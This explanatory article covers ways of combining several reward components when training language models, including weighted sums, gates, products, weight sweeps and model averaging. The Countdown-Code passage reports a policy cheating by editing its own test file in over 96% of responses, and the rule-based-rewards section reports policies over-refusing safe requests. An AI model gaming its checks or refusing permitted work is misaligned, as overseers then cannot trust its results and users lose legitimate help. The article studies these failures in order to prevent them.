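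In larger models, too, the choice of base model made more difference than the choice of algorithm. With dynamic reward weighting, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Most of these results come from single runs. One comparison used three runs per method on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Dynamic reward weighting finished with an accuracy of 0.361 and equal fixed weights with 0.359, so adapting the weights recovered essentially none of the accuracy lost by combining the components.

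Some algorithms did well on one component at the expense of another. On an instruction-following task, the Lagrangian method followed instructions best, but its conciseness score was 0.582, below the 0.85 its constraint required. Another method ended up giving one-token responses. Of the ten algorithms, only fixed weights, dynamic reward weighting and the new method kept all three scores above 0.69.

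### Raising the weight of a component that stalls

The new method is called COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting. It uses the local covariance law, under which a component improves when it has a positive covariance with the combined reward. COVER tracks a moving average of each component's covariance with the advantages and compares it with a target. If the average is below the target, COVER raises the weight:

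ln(new weight) = ln(weight) + step size × shortfall

The method never lowers a weight directly, but a component's share of the total shrinks when another weight grows. Lu and Jiang tried several accuracy targets on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with three runs for each target.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 tokens |
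| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 tokens |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 tokens |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 tokens |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 tokens |

The highest target cut the drop in accuracy by about a third, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The accuracy gain is promising but uncertain, because the test set had only 100 problems and final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

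COVER's feedback contributed little to this result. The covariance normally lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and the weight on accuracy rose at every step, much as it would under a preset schedule. A developer could write such a schedule by hand, or a larger fixed weight might work as well.

The target also has to suit the model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 worked best, raising final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449. With a target of 0.40, accuracy after 210 steps was 0.160, about half the figure for fixed weights, although results at this size varied greatly between runs.

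COVER did best when a component declined slowly. On a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 with fixed weights and to 0.475 with COVER. On a summarisation task, the score for covering the main points fell by almost half within ten steps. By then COVER had raised its share of the weight from 33% to only 35%, and the final score was no better than with fixed weights.

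A low covariance can also mean that a component has no room left to improve. On the safety task with the toxicity classifier, harmlessness started near its maximum, so its covariance was almost zero. COVER raised the harmlessness weight at every step, to about 70% of the total. This did no visible harm, but it moved weight toward a saturated component instead of away from it. If the harmlessness score had been noisier, most of the update could have come from meaningless differences.

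On the instruction-following task, Lu and Jiang tested whether the timing of COVER's weight changes mattered or only the average weights. They fixed the weights at COVER's averages over a whole run. COVER followed instructions better than this fixed version (0.714 against 0.676) and was more concise, but it scored lower on helpfulness, which they measured by word count. They suggest that timing matters. However, equal fixed weights scored 0.693 on following instructions, and COVER's lead of 0.021 over them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.039 between the equal-weight runs.

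## Can the components be combined other than by a weighted sum?

Whatever the weight, a sum lets a high score on one component offset a low score on the other. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example with two responses to the same prompt. One, here called balanced, has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two qualities. The other, here called lopsided, has a 45% chance on the first quality and a 99% chance on the second. Let the first quality be helpfulness (r1) and the second harmlessness (r2).

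Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the balanced response scores 2.2 points above the reference on each component. The lopsided response scores 0.2 below the reference on helpfulness and 4.6 above it on harmlessness. Each response's differences add up to 4.4, so equal weights give them the same score, even though the lopsided response would probably lose to the reference on helpfulness.

Rules other than the weighted sum break the tie. In the table, r1 and r2 are the reward margins over the reference on the two components, and p1 and p2 are the probabilities of beating the reference on each. Totals are comparable only within a row.

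| Rule | Reward | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r1 + r2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Condition | r1 + r2 if r1 ≥ 0, otherwise r1 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| Product | p1 · p2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | ln p1 + ln p2 | −0.21 | −0.81 |

### Llama 2's switching rule

An early alternative to the sum used only one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. The reward for a response was:

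- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases

Training then converted this number back to an unbounded scale and standardised it.

If we use the chances above as scores, the balanced response wins on an ordinary prompt, by 0.90 to 0.45. On a tagged prompt the lopsided response wins, by 0.99 to 0.90, because helpfulness no longer counts. Oddly, the rule also means that on an ordinary prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, which is more than a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets.

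The switch works well only if the score that controls it is accurate. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On an untagged prompt, any unsafe response above the threshold received its full helpfulness score.

### Paying the second reward only when the first passes

Conditioning, also called gating, keeps the first reward and adds the second only if the first reaches a threshold t:

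reward = r1 + ν·r2 if r1 ≥ t, otherwise r1

Liu and colleagues recommend conditioning one component on the other when one is much easier than the other. In their mathematics experiments, the plain sum rewarded short answers even when they were wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, calls this the additive trap. If the reward for brevity is given only for correct answers, a wrong answer receives 0, a correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 1 + ν.

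The table compares the two designs for the 7-billion-parameter model, with both weights at 1 and rule checks for both rewards. "Too long" again means over 4,000 tokens.

| Training | Length reward | AIME: correct | AIME: too long | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | plain | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO | conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
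| GDPO | plain | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| GDPO | conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |

With GDPO, conditioning turned a loss of accuracy on AIME into a gain, but it also increased the number of overlong answers. None of the lower weights tried on the plain length reward had produced such a gain. With GRPO, the looser length limit recovered only part of the lost accuracy on AIME and did not change the average.

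The policy also responded more predictably to later changes in the weight. As Liu and colleagues lowered the conditioned reward's weight from 1 to 0.25, average accuracy under GRPO rose at every step, from 68.3% to 70.6%. The plain reward had produced no clear trend. Under GDPO, accuracy with the conditioned reward rose from 70.4% to 71.2% and never fell between steps, although most of the increase in overlong answers came with the first reduction in the weight.

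Early in training, when the policy rarely solves a problem, a gate leaves most groups with no signal from either reward because they contain no correct answer. This matters little if the second reward is for length, but it could stall training if the policy needs that reward to learn something required for passing, such as the format. *FACES* (2026), which trains models for emotional support conversations, avoids the problem with a warm-up stage in which the reward is a plain sum of format and response quality, before gating begins.

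The threshold also makes the reward jump. In the example, the lopsided response has a 45% chance on helpfulness and earns −0.2. At 51% it would pass the gate and earn 4.6, more than the balanced response, because the rule is an ordinary sum above the threshold. A jump is natural in mathematics, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. But with a learned reward model, an error of a quarter of a point could determine whether the second reward counts at all. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that hard gates failed when the main reward was a learned, continuous score.

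### When every response passes

A gate affects only the responses that fail it. When every answer in a group is correct, the second reward alone still determines the update, as it would without a gate.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, consider groups of eight responses under GDPO. If all eight are correct and one has a slightly lower length score, that response gets −2.47 before the batch step, whether the gap in length score is 0.5 or 0.01. If four are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87. GDPO can therefore penalize a correct answer more for a trivial difference in length than it penalizes a wrong answer for being wrong.

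Leng and colleagues measured the consequences by training three models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Every task had a length reward gated by the main score, and writing also had a learned preference score gated in the same way. The main scores came from rule checks, except in writing, where an AI judge graded the text against a rubric. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, dropping all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weight instead raised the mathematics score far less.

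Their remedy, CONCUR, adjusts the second reward's normalised scores as little as possible to meet two conditions:

1. A response with a higher main score never gets a lower second score.
2. Responses with the maximum main score all get the same second score.

On the same model, this method scored 48.8 in mathematics and 68.6 in writing, compared with 41.3 and 62.3 for GDPO. The writing gains were smaller when measured by a second AI judge that was not used in training.

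The gain in mathematics comes with a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. All correct answers have the maximum main score, so under the second condition the length reward no longer favours a short correct answer over a long one. The length scores of correct answers fell during training, which defeats the purpose of the length reward if a developer added it to save computing costs.

### Multiplying the scores

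Multiplying the components requires no threshold, but a low score on either one still limits the total. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied a rule check by a learned score. The rule check, or verifier, gives 1 if the response passes and 0 otherwise. The learned score comes from a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a response came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the policy. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes.

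The product of the two components was compared with their plain sum on two coding tasks. In the first, the policy had to fix bugs in Python programs, with human-written fixes as demonstrations. The sum and the product gave similar results. The product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small, whereas training on the verifier alone produced wholesale rewrites.

The second task, Countdown-Code, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The policy returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the test. The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. Whether the components were added or multiplied made a large difference. With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in about 1% of responses. When the verifier was the only reward, the policy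 cheated in over 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty.

A calculation with invented discriminator scores explains why the sum is vulnerable.

| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| edits the test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Under the sum, a hacked answer keeps the verifier's full point, however low its discriminator score. A policy that solves 20% of problems averages a reward of 0.7 for honest attempts, and hacking gets a higher reward until the policy can solve more than 52%. Under the product, the low discriminator score cancels the verifier's point. The same policy's honest attempts average 0.1, and honest attempts get a higher reward than hacking once a policy solves more than 4% of problems.

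The two rewards conflict less in bug fixing. A small edit looks more like a human fix whether or not it passes the tests, and keeping the edit small doesn't prevent it from passing. A model trained on the sum therefore has no comparable shortcut.

The same property makes the product sensitive to the discriminator's mistakes. If a correct but unusual solution gets a discriminator score of 0.02, its reward is as low as the hacked answer's, while a sum would still give it 1.02. Errors also compound when there are many factors. If a judge wrongly halves one of five scores of 0.8, their average falls by 10% but their product falls by half. *FACES* limits this effect by averaging three scores for how well the model understood the user before applying its multiplicative gates.

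Multiplying the components also requires scores that can't be negative. If the second score is negative, a response that passes the verifier gets a lower reward than one that fails, and two negative scores multiply to a positive reward. Raw reward model scores have an arbitrary zero point, so they are unsuitable until the developer converts them to something like a probability.

### Does a product remove the weight?

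Multiplication has no explicit ν, but it does have implicit weights. For small changes in the scores:

change in p1·p2 ≈ p2 × (change in p1) + p1 × (change in p2)

Each component's weight is the other component's current score. The weights are equal for the balanced response. For the lopsided response, helpfulness has a weight of 0.99 and harmlessness 0.45, so training gains more from improving helpfulness, the weaker quality.

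*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses this property to control length. It multiplies the main reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

When the main reward is multiplied by a length score, an answer that scores zero on the main reward gets no credit for being short. In the paper's comparison, adding the length score reduced task performance at every weight tried, while multiplying by it let performance keep improving.

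Multiplication worked with both a learned preference score and a rule check as the main reward. With the preference score, it matched ordinary GRPO's result on the chat test where GRPO had doubled the length of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, and it used 42% fewer tokens. With a rule check on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on AIME with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 for GRPO.

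The constant α still acts as a weight. At α = 0.33, an answer half the average length keeps 86% of its main reward, and one twice the average length keeps 60%. At α = 1, they keep 67% and 33%. Training at α = 1 made answers much shorter but improved performance only a little.

Other comparisons found smaller differences between products and sums. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplying the quality and diversity scores worked better than adding them on one chat benchmark, and about equally well on another and on a novelty test. *Self-Harmony* (2025) set the weights in the sum to match each component's influence in the product. Both versions reached similar accuracy in mathematics, though the product learned slightly faster at first. The approximation above predicts this similarity if the scores stay in a narrow range. The product's advantage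 seems largest when a policy can easily earn one reward while failing on the other.

### Diminishing returns

A developer can also keep the sum but transform each score first, so that further gains on an already good component count for less. Wang and colleagues derive one such transformation for learned reward models:

transformed score = ln σ(r − reference score)

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. The transformed score is therefore the logarithm of p, the chance of beating the reference response, and its slope with respect to the raw score is 1 − p. For the lopsided response, a small gain in raw helpfulness raises the transformed helpfulness score by 0.55 times the gain, but the same gain in raw harmlessness raises the transformed harmlessness score by only 0.01 times the gain.

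The transformation also reduces the reward for distinctions that a reward model probably can't make reliably. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and a second has a 99.9% chance. The second response's raw score is 2.3 points higher. With β = 1, this difference would lead the ideal policy to multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01.

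Adding two transformed scores resembles requiring both qualities because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

ln p1 + ln p2 = ln(p1 · p2)

If "good" means better than the reference, and the two judgements of a given response are independent, p1·p2 is the probability that the response is good in both respects. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by p1·p2 and rescales. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only responses judged good on both qualities would give the same distribution. The probability of the balanced response relative to the lopsided one increases by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 400.

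Independence is a strong assumption, since an annotator who dislikes a response may rate it lower on every quality. The assumption hardly matters in this example, because however the two qualities depend on each other, the balanced response is good on both between 80% and 90% of the time, and the lopsided one between 44% and 45%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores. As a baseline, they trained on plain weighted sums with w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. They then used a larger reward model, which had no part in training, to measure how often a response beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better across the range of KL divergences, and at high divergences the plain sum's results got worse. The advantage at low divergences is more informative, because over-optimisation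 is unlikely to explain it. The measure somewhat favours the transformation, because it doesn't count responses that are excellent on one quality but slightly below the median on the other.

The logarithm has no lower limit, so a very poor score on one component can outweigh any success on the other. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the probability p itself as the reward, averaged over several reference responses. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but adding two such rewards no longer works like a requirement for both qualities. A response with chances of 99% and 1% earns the same total as one with 50% on each.

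The choice of reference response implicitly weights the two components. If the reference has a lower helpfulness score, most responses look helpful enough by comparison, so training concentrates on harmlessness. In the example, lowering the reference's helpfulness score by two points shrinks the balanced response's advantage from a factor of 1.8 to 1.04, and lowering it by three points puts the lopsided response ahead.

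Setting the reference to the same fixed score for every prompt doesn't work either, because a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts. When Wang and colleagues tried this with helpfulness alone, the results were worse than with raw scores. They used their sweep of plain weights to help choose the references for the combined reward. In reinforcement learning, the best weight w on helpfulness had been 0.6, so they set the helpfulness reference high, at the 75th percentile of the starting policy's scores. For best-of-n sampling, where w = 0.5 had worked best, they used the median for both components.

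## How can a weight be chosen and checked?

A developer can choose the weight before training, search for it during training, or use a training method that allows the weight to be chosen afterwards. The table lists the main options for two components.

| Approach | Training runs | What else it needs | To change the weight later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at several weights and compare | one per weight and random seed | a held-out evaluator | train again |
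| Fit the weight to ranked responses | one, after a quick fit | example responses in a known order of quality | refit and train again |
| Search during training | one long run | an evaluator that can rate the policy many times | search again |
| Average the parameters of separate models | one per component | the same architecture and starting model | average again |
| Mix the predictions of separate models | one per component | a shared vocabulary and memory for every model | change a setting |
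| Train one policy that accepts a weight | one | training at many different weights | change a setting |

Someone also has to judge the responses by something other than the two training scores. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that all their methods, with fixed or adaptive weights, need at least some access to the true objective. They suggest occasionally pausing training so that people can rate the policy. The last three options in the table only postpone this check, because a developer or user still has to find out which weight gives good answers.

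### Running a sweep

A sweep needs no special algorithm, but it is easy to run one whose results can't be used to choose a weight. The following procedure avoids the main weaknesses of the published sweeps.

1. Choose the held-out evaluator before training, and include tests of qualities that neither component scores. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o had no measure of sycophancy.
2. Put the components on a common scale. Sample several responses from the reference model to each of a few hundred prompts, find each component's typical standard deviation within a prompt, and divide the component by it. Keep the same divisors for the whole sweep.
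3. Space the trial weights by ratio, for example ν = 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to w = 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Equal steps in ν would put most of the trials where r2 dominates.
4. Hold the KL divergence equal, either by adjusting β during each run or by saving frequent checkpoints and comparing those at the same divergence.
5. Train at each weight with at least three random seeds.
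6. Plot average r1 against average r2, and plot the evaluator's rating against the weight.
7. Try new weights between the best two, then rate the winner on fresh prompts. The highest of several noisy ratings usually owes something to luck.
8. Retest the chosen weight and its neighbours after changing the base model, a reward model or the length of training.

Testing five weights with three seeds each takes 15 runs. If that is too many, a developer could run each weight once and then repeat only the two or three best with other seeds.

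The results below are invented. The component scores are gains over the reference model in standard deviations, all measured at the same KL divergence. The ratings are how often people preferred the trained policy's response to the reference model's.

| w | r1 | r2 | Combined reward | Average rating | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 1.36 | 54% | 50–57% |
| 0.75 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 1.15 | 61% | 58–63% |
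| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 66% | 64–69% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 67% | 64–69% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 58% | 55–62% |

The policy trained at w = 0.9 has the highest combined reward and the lowest rating. Even if both components were perfectly accurate, the combined reward would be a poor guide to choosing w, because picking the weight that maximizes it leads to an extreme weight. For any one policy, the combined reward is a straight-line function of w. Ideal training at each w finds the policy whose line is highest at that w, and the maximum of a set of straight lines always peaks at one end of the range.

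Scoring every policy at one common weight doesn't help us choose a weight, because the policy trained at that weight should score highest. For example, if we score all five at w = 0.5, the policy trained at 0.5 gets 0.90 and no other gets more than 0.84.

People's ratings favour weights of 0.5 and 0.25, but don't show which of the two is better. If the true difference is one percentage point, it would take about 18,000 comparisons per policy to make that difference twice its standard error. Collecting that many is rarely worthwhile, since people would rate the two policies about equally. The policies still behave quite differently, with r1 nearly twice as high at 0.5 as at 0.25, so the developer can choose between them on other grounds.

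The table doesn't show why ratings fall as w rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Perhaps r1 has passed its proxy point, or raters dislike the loss of r2. The developer could find out by asking raters about each quality separately. Suppose r1 measures helpfulness and r2 measures safety. If raters find the 0.9 policy less helpful than the 0.5 policy, r1 has stopped tracking helpfulness. If they find it more helpful but less safe, r1 still tracks helpfulness, and 0.9 is too high a weight for those raters.

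### Fitting weights to ranked responses

If a developer can rank several responses in advance, a small regression can find weights that produce that ranking. Mu, Helyar and colleagues used this approach at OpenAI to add safety rules to a learned helpfulness score (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024).

They broke their safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then:

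total reward = helpfulness score + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + wₙ·φₙ

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1. Most are the grader's probabilities for single statements, and five others combine statements into classes such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with empathy.

To fit the weights, a model writes four responses to each prompt on request. For a request that calls for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules fix their order. For each pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss is:

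max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

This is called a hinge loss. It is zero once a leads by at least one point, so pairs where a already has that lead do not affect the fit.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a working piece of malware and 0.5 to a polite refusal. With one added feature that is 1 for disallowed content and 0 otherwise, the refusal scores at least one point higher if the feature's weight is −2.5 or lower. If the helpfulness scores had twice the spread, the weight would have to be −4 or lower for the same lead. A fitted weight therefore adapts to the reward model's arbitrary scale, unlike a hand-picked one.

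The fit runs on a laptop in a couple of minutes. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions and generated the ranked responses automatically for about 6,700 prompts, although around 300 prompts per category would have been enough for a low error rate. More of the work comes during training, when the grader has to assess 13 to 18 statements about each response to a safety prompt.

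A developer can also test the reward before training the policy by counting how often a flawed response outranks the ideal one on held-out examples. For requests the policy should answer, this error rate was 32.67% with the smallest grader and 1.52% with the largest. In the training runs, larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same.

The next table shows human ratings of the largest policies. The raters were members of the research team but didn't know which policy had generated each response.

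| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| Helpfulness and fitted rules | 97.27% | 97.01% |

The policy trained on human labels originally refused every safe request in the test. Too few of the safety comparisons in its reward model's data showed a refusal losing to a helpful answer. This imbalance caused the refusals even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the data. The researchers corrected the imbalance before running the comparison above.

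Mu and colleagues also compared fitted weights with weights they set by hand. They gave an ideal response 1 point, disallowed content −1, and the other classes values in between, then tried the same weights multiplied by ten. The comparison used a smaller policy and an automatic evaluation that reuses the grader's statements, so the evaluation isn't fully independent.

| Weights | Without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
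|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The hand-set weights gave safer policies that refused more often, so fitting the weights mostly led to a different balance between safety and refusal rate. Fitting had its clearest advantage in the style of refusals, where hand-set weights without the multiplier failed almost completely.

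Fitting doesn't remove every choice. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer also moved the policy along the trade-off, so the mix of prompts acts as another weight. The one-point margin in the loss is also a choice, and its effect depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In an ideal policy, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 when β = 1, but by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so a margin that is barely enough under a strong penalty may be excessive under a weak one.

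The ranked responses also predate training, so they can't include exploits the policy discovers later. And the method needs rules that a grader can check. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to something like essay quality, although a developer could keep a learned score for overall quality and add rules for specific faults.

### Searching during one run

Moskovitz and colleagues ran a Nelder-Mead search during training to choose a target for each component. The adaptive multipliers then adjust the weights to hold the policy at those targets.

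With two components, the search keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle on a graph. The policy trains towards each pair in turn, and the evaluator rates the resulting policy. The search then tries to replace the pair with the lowest rating. Suppose the three pairs, with METEOR first and intent second, are (0.18, 0.42), (0.20, 0.46) and (0.22, 0.44), and the first has the lowest rating. The midpoint of the other two is (0.21, 0.45). Reflecting the first pair through that midpoint gives (0.24, 0.48), which the search tries next.

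If the reflected pair beats the other two, the search tries a point further in the same direction, (0.27, 0.51). If it does badly, the search tries a point between the worst pair and the midpoint, here (0.195, 0.435). If that fails too, the triangle shrinks towards its best corner.

To make the search work better, the researchers started it near the untrained policy's scores, because triangles chosen at random often included impossible combinations, such as very high METEOR with very low intent. They also limited each pair to an eighth of the run and reused an earlier rating whenever a new pair was within 5% of one the policy had already reached.

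One search took about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with roughly 100 hours for ten preliminary runs and a final run. However, the search compares only nearby points, so it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better pair exists elsewhere. One run stopped this way, while others reached the best point on the fitted surface. Restarting from a different triangle would help, but it would require another run.

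The evaluator in this experiment was a formula, so the ratings required no human raters. With human raters, each new pair would need another round of ratings, and a noisy result could turn the triangle in the wrong direction. Repeated use also makes the evaluator part of the optimisation, so the developer should rate the final policy with a second evaluator that the search never uses.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

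The remaining approaches let someone pick the weight after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model on each reward, starting both from the same model, and then averaged the parameters:

parameters = w · (parameters trained on r1) + (1−w) · (parameters trained on r2)

Two training runs therefore give a policy for every w, and the average costs no more to use than a single model.

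Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a poor network, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. But models fine-tuned from a shared starting point stay close together, and in these experiments the averaged models generally scored above a straight line between the scores of the two originals.

For language tasks, the researchers used LLaMA-7B and learned reward models. On two summarisation datasets, they compared the averaged models with models retrained at each weight, measuring the area between each set of results and an ideal point (smaller is better). Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while retraining scored 0.340 and 1.186. Averaging was thus about as good as retraining at each weight and needed a fraction of the training. The researchers used the same reward models for training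 and test scores, so the comparison can't be used to detect over-optimisation.

Rame and colleagues give a proof only for a simplified case, and they describe the method's main assumptions as working hypotheses. The averaging coefficient need not equal the w a developer would have used in the reward. They found that using the same number worked nearly as well as tuning the coefficient on validation data, but this was in image captioning, with formulas as rewards.

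According to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), a later method, Bone Soups, gets better trade-offs by training each of the averaged models on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single one. *Evolutionary Soups* itself lets the averaging coefficients depend on the prompt and differ between layers of the network.

### Mixing predictions during generation

Averaging the models' predictions has a firmer theoretical basis than averaging their parameters. Earlier, the ideal policy for a reward turned out to be the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β). If one policy is ideal for r1 and another is ideal for r2, with the same β and reference model, then:

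(policy 1)^w × (policy 2)^(1−w) ∝ reference × exp((w·r1 + (1−w)·r2)/β)

The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted average. Nobody has to train it, because multiplying the two existing policies' probabilities gives the same distribution.

The formula applies to whole responses, and there are too many possible responses to list. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies it one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest product at each step. This is an approximation. Suppose both policies give the first words X and Y equal probability. After Y they agree completely, but after X each gives 99% probability to a continuation that the other gives 1%. With w = 0.5, the token-by-token rule treats X and Y as tied, but the exact formula gives Y an 83% probability, because any response that begins with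 X is very unlikely under at least one policy.

The approximation still worked well in practice. With learned rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, it scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging parameters. It generally matched or beat retraining on summaries, but fell behind when balancing harmlessness against humour.

Prediction mixing can combine models of different sizes because the models only need to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed 13-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. But with this method, every model has to process every token. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing each model as a small set of changes to a common base.

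They also warn that higher rewards aren't enough to show that a method is better, because the policy may be over-optimising. They couldn't measure the mixed policy's KL divergence directly, so they published sample responses to show that the policy hadn't drifted far. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines both approaches. It averages models for the requested weight, then adjusts the averaged model's predictions during generation using a second model that estimates future reward.

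### Training one policy to accept a weight

A third way to postpone the choice is to make w an input to the policy. During training, w varies from batch to batch, and the reward uses the same w the policy received. Wang et al. (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, reported that such a policy gave better trade-offs than earlier methods on two summarisation datasets. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, say that existing methods either take too much compute to train or don't steer the model enough, and propose a version for direct preference training. *One Model for All* trains a single policy for different users' preferences.

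LambdaMix, the method in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, is a recent example with detailed comparisons. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. The effective parameters are the original ones plus w times the first adapter plus (1−w) times the second. This resembles a rewarded soup, but LambdaMix trains the adapters together at many values of w, which corrects combinations that work badly.

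On a 9-billion-parameter model with learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores, changing w moved average helpfulness over a range of 1.93 points when training varied both the adapters and the reward. The range was 0.12 points when training varied only the adapters and 0.14 when it varied only the reward.

LambdaMix used 32,000 training responses to cover all the weights, while five fixed-weight models used 32,000 each, or 160,000 in total. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, while the better of the fixed-weight models scored 5.04 and 7.75. This is surprising because each fixed-weight model used all its responses to train for a single weight. LambdaMix had twice as many trainable parameters, which may account for some of the gap. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, a method that switches between separately trained adapters covered the trade-off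 better than LambdaMix.

The method also worked with rule checks. On mathematics problems with instructions about format, length or wording, raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 increased a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% and reduced its compliance with the instructions from 97.8% to 74.5%. No increase in the weight lowered accuracy or raised compliance.

These are averages, and individual responses can differ from them. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the 9-billion-parameter model refused with all the weight on harmlessness. Its answer scored 5.8 for harmlessness at equal weights, but 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness. A developer who offers a setting labelled "safer" should check how often it makes an individual answer less safe.

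Another option is to generate several responses and select one by the user's own criteria, but a policy trained on a fixed weight may produce responses too similar for this to help. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* gives an example in which responses are numbers y between 0 and 1, with r1 = 1 − y² and r2 = 1 − (1 − y)². A policy trained with equal weights and no KL penalty always outputs 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both components, so drawing more samples doesn't help. A policy that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability averages only 0.5 on each component, but a user who draws four samples and picks the best for either component averages 0.94 on that component.

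### What data can settle about the weight

Part of the choice of weight is an ordinary prediction problem. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses and say which is better overall. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be response A's lead over response B on the two components. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·Δ1 + b·Δ2)))

A standard logistic regression finds the coefficients a and b that best predict the annotators' choices, and the corresponding weight is w = a/(a + b). More comparisons make the estimate more precise, and held-out comparisons show how well the fitted model predicts their choices.

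The fitted weight depends on how accurate each score is as well as how much annotators care about what it's meant to measure. If r1 is a noisy measure of helpfulness, the regression lowers a, even for annotators who care about helpfulness as much as harmlessness. This helps predict annotators' preferences, but it doesn't protect against errors that appear only when training pushes the policy towards unusual responses, so the developer still has to evaluate the trained policy.

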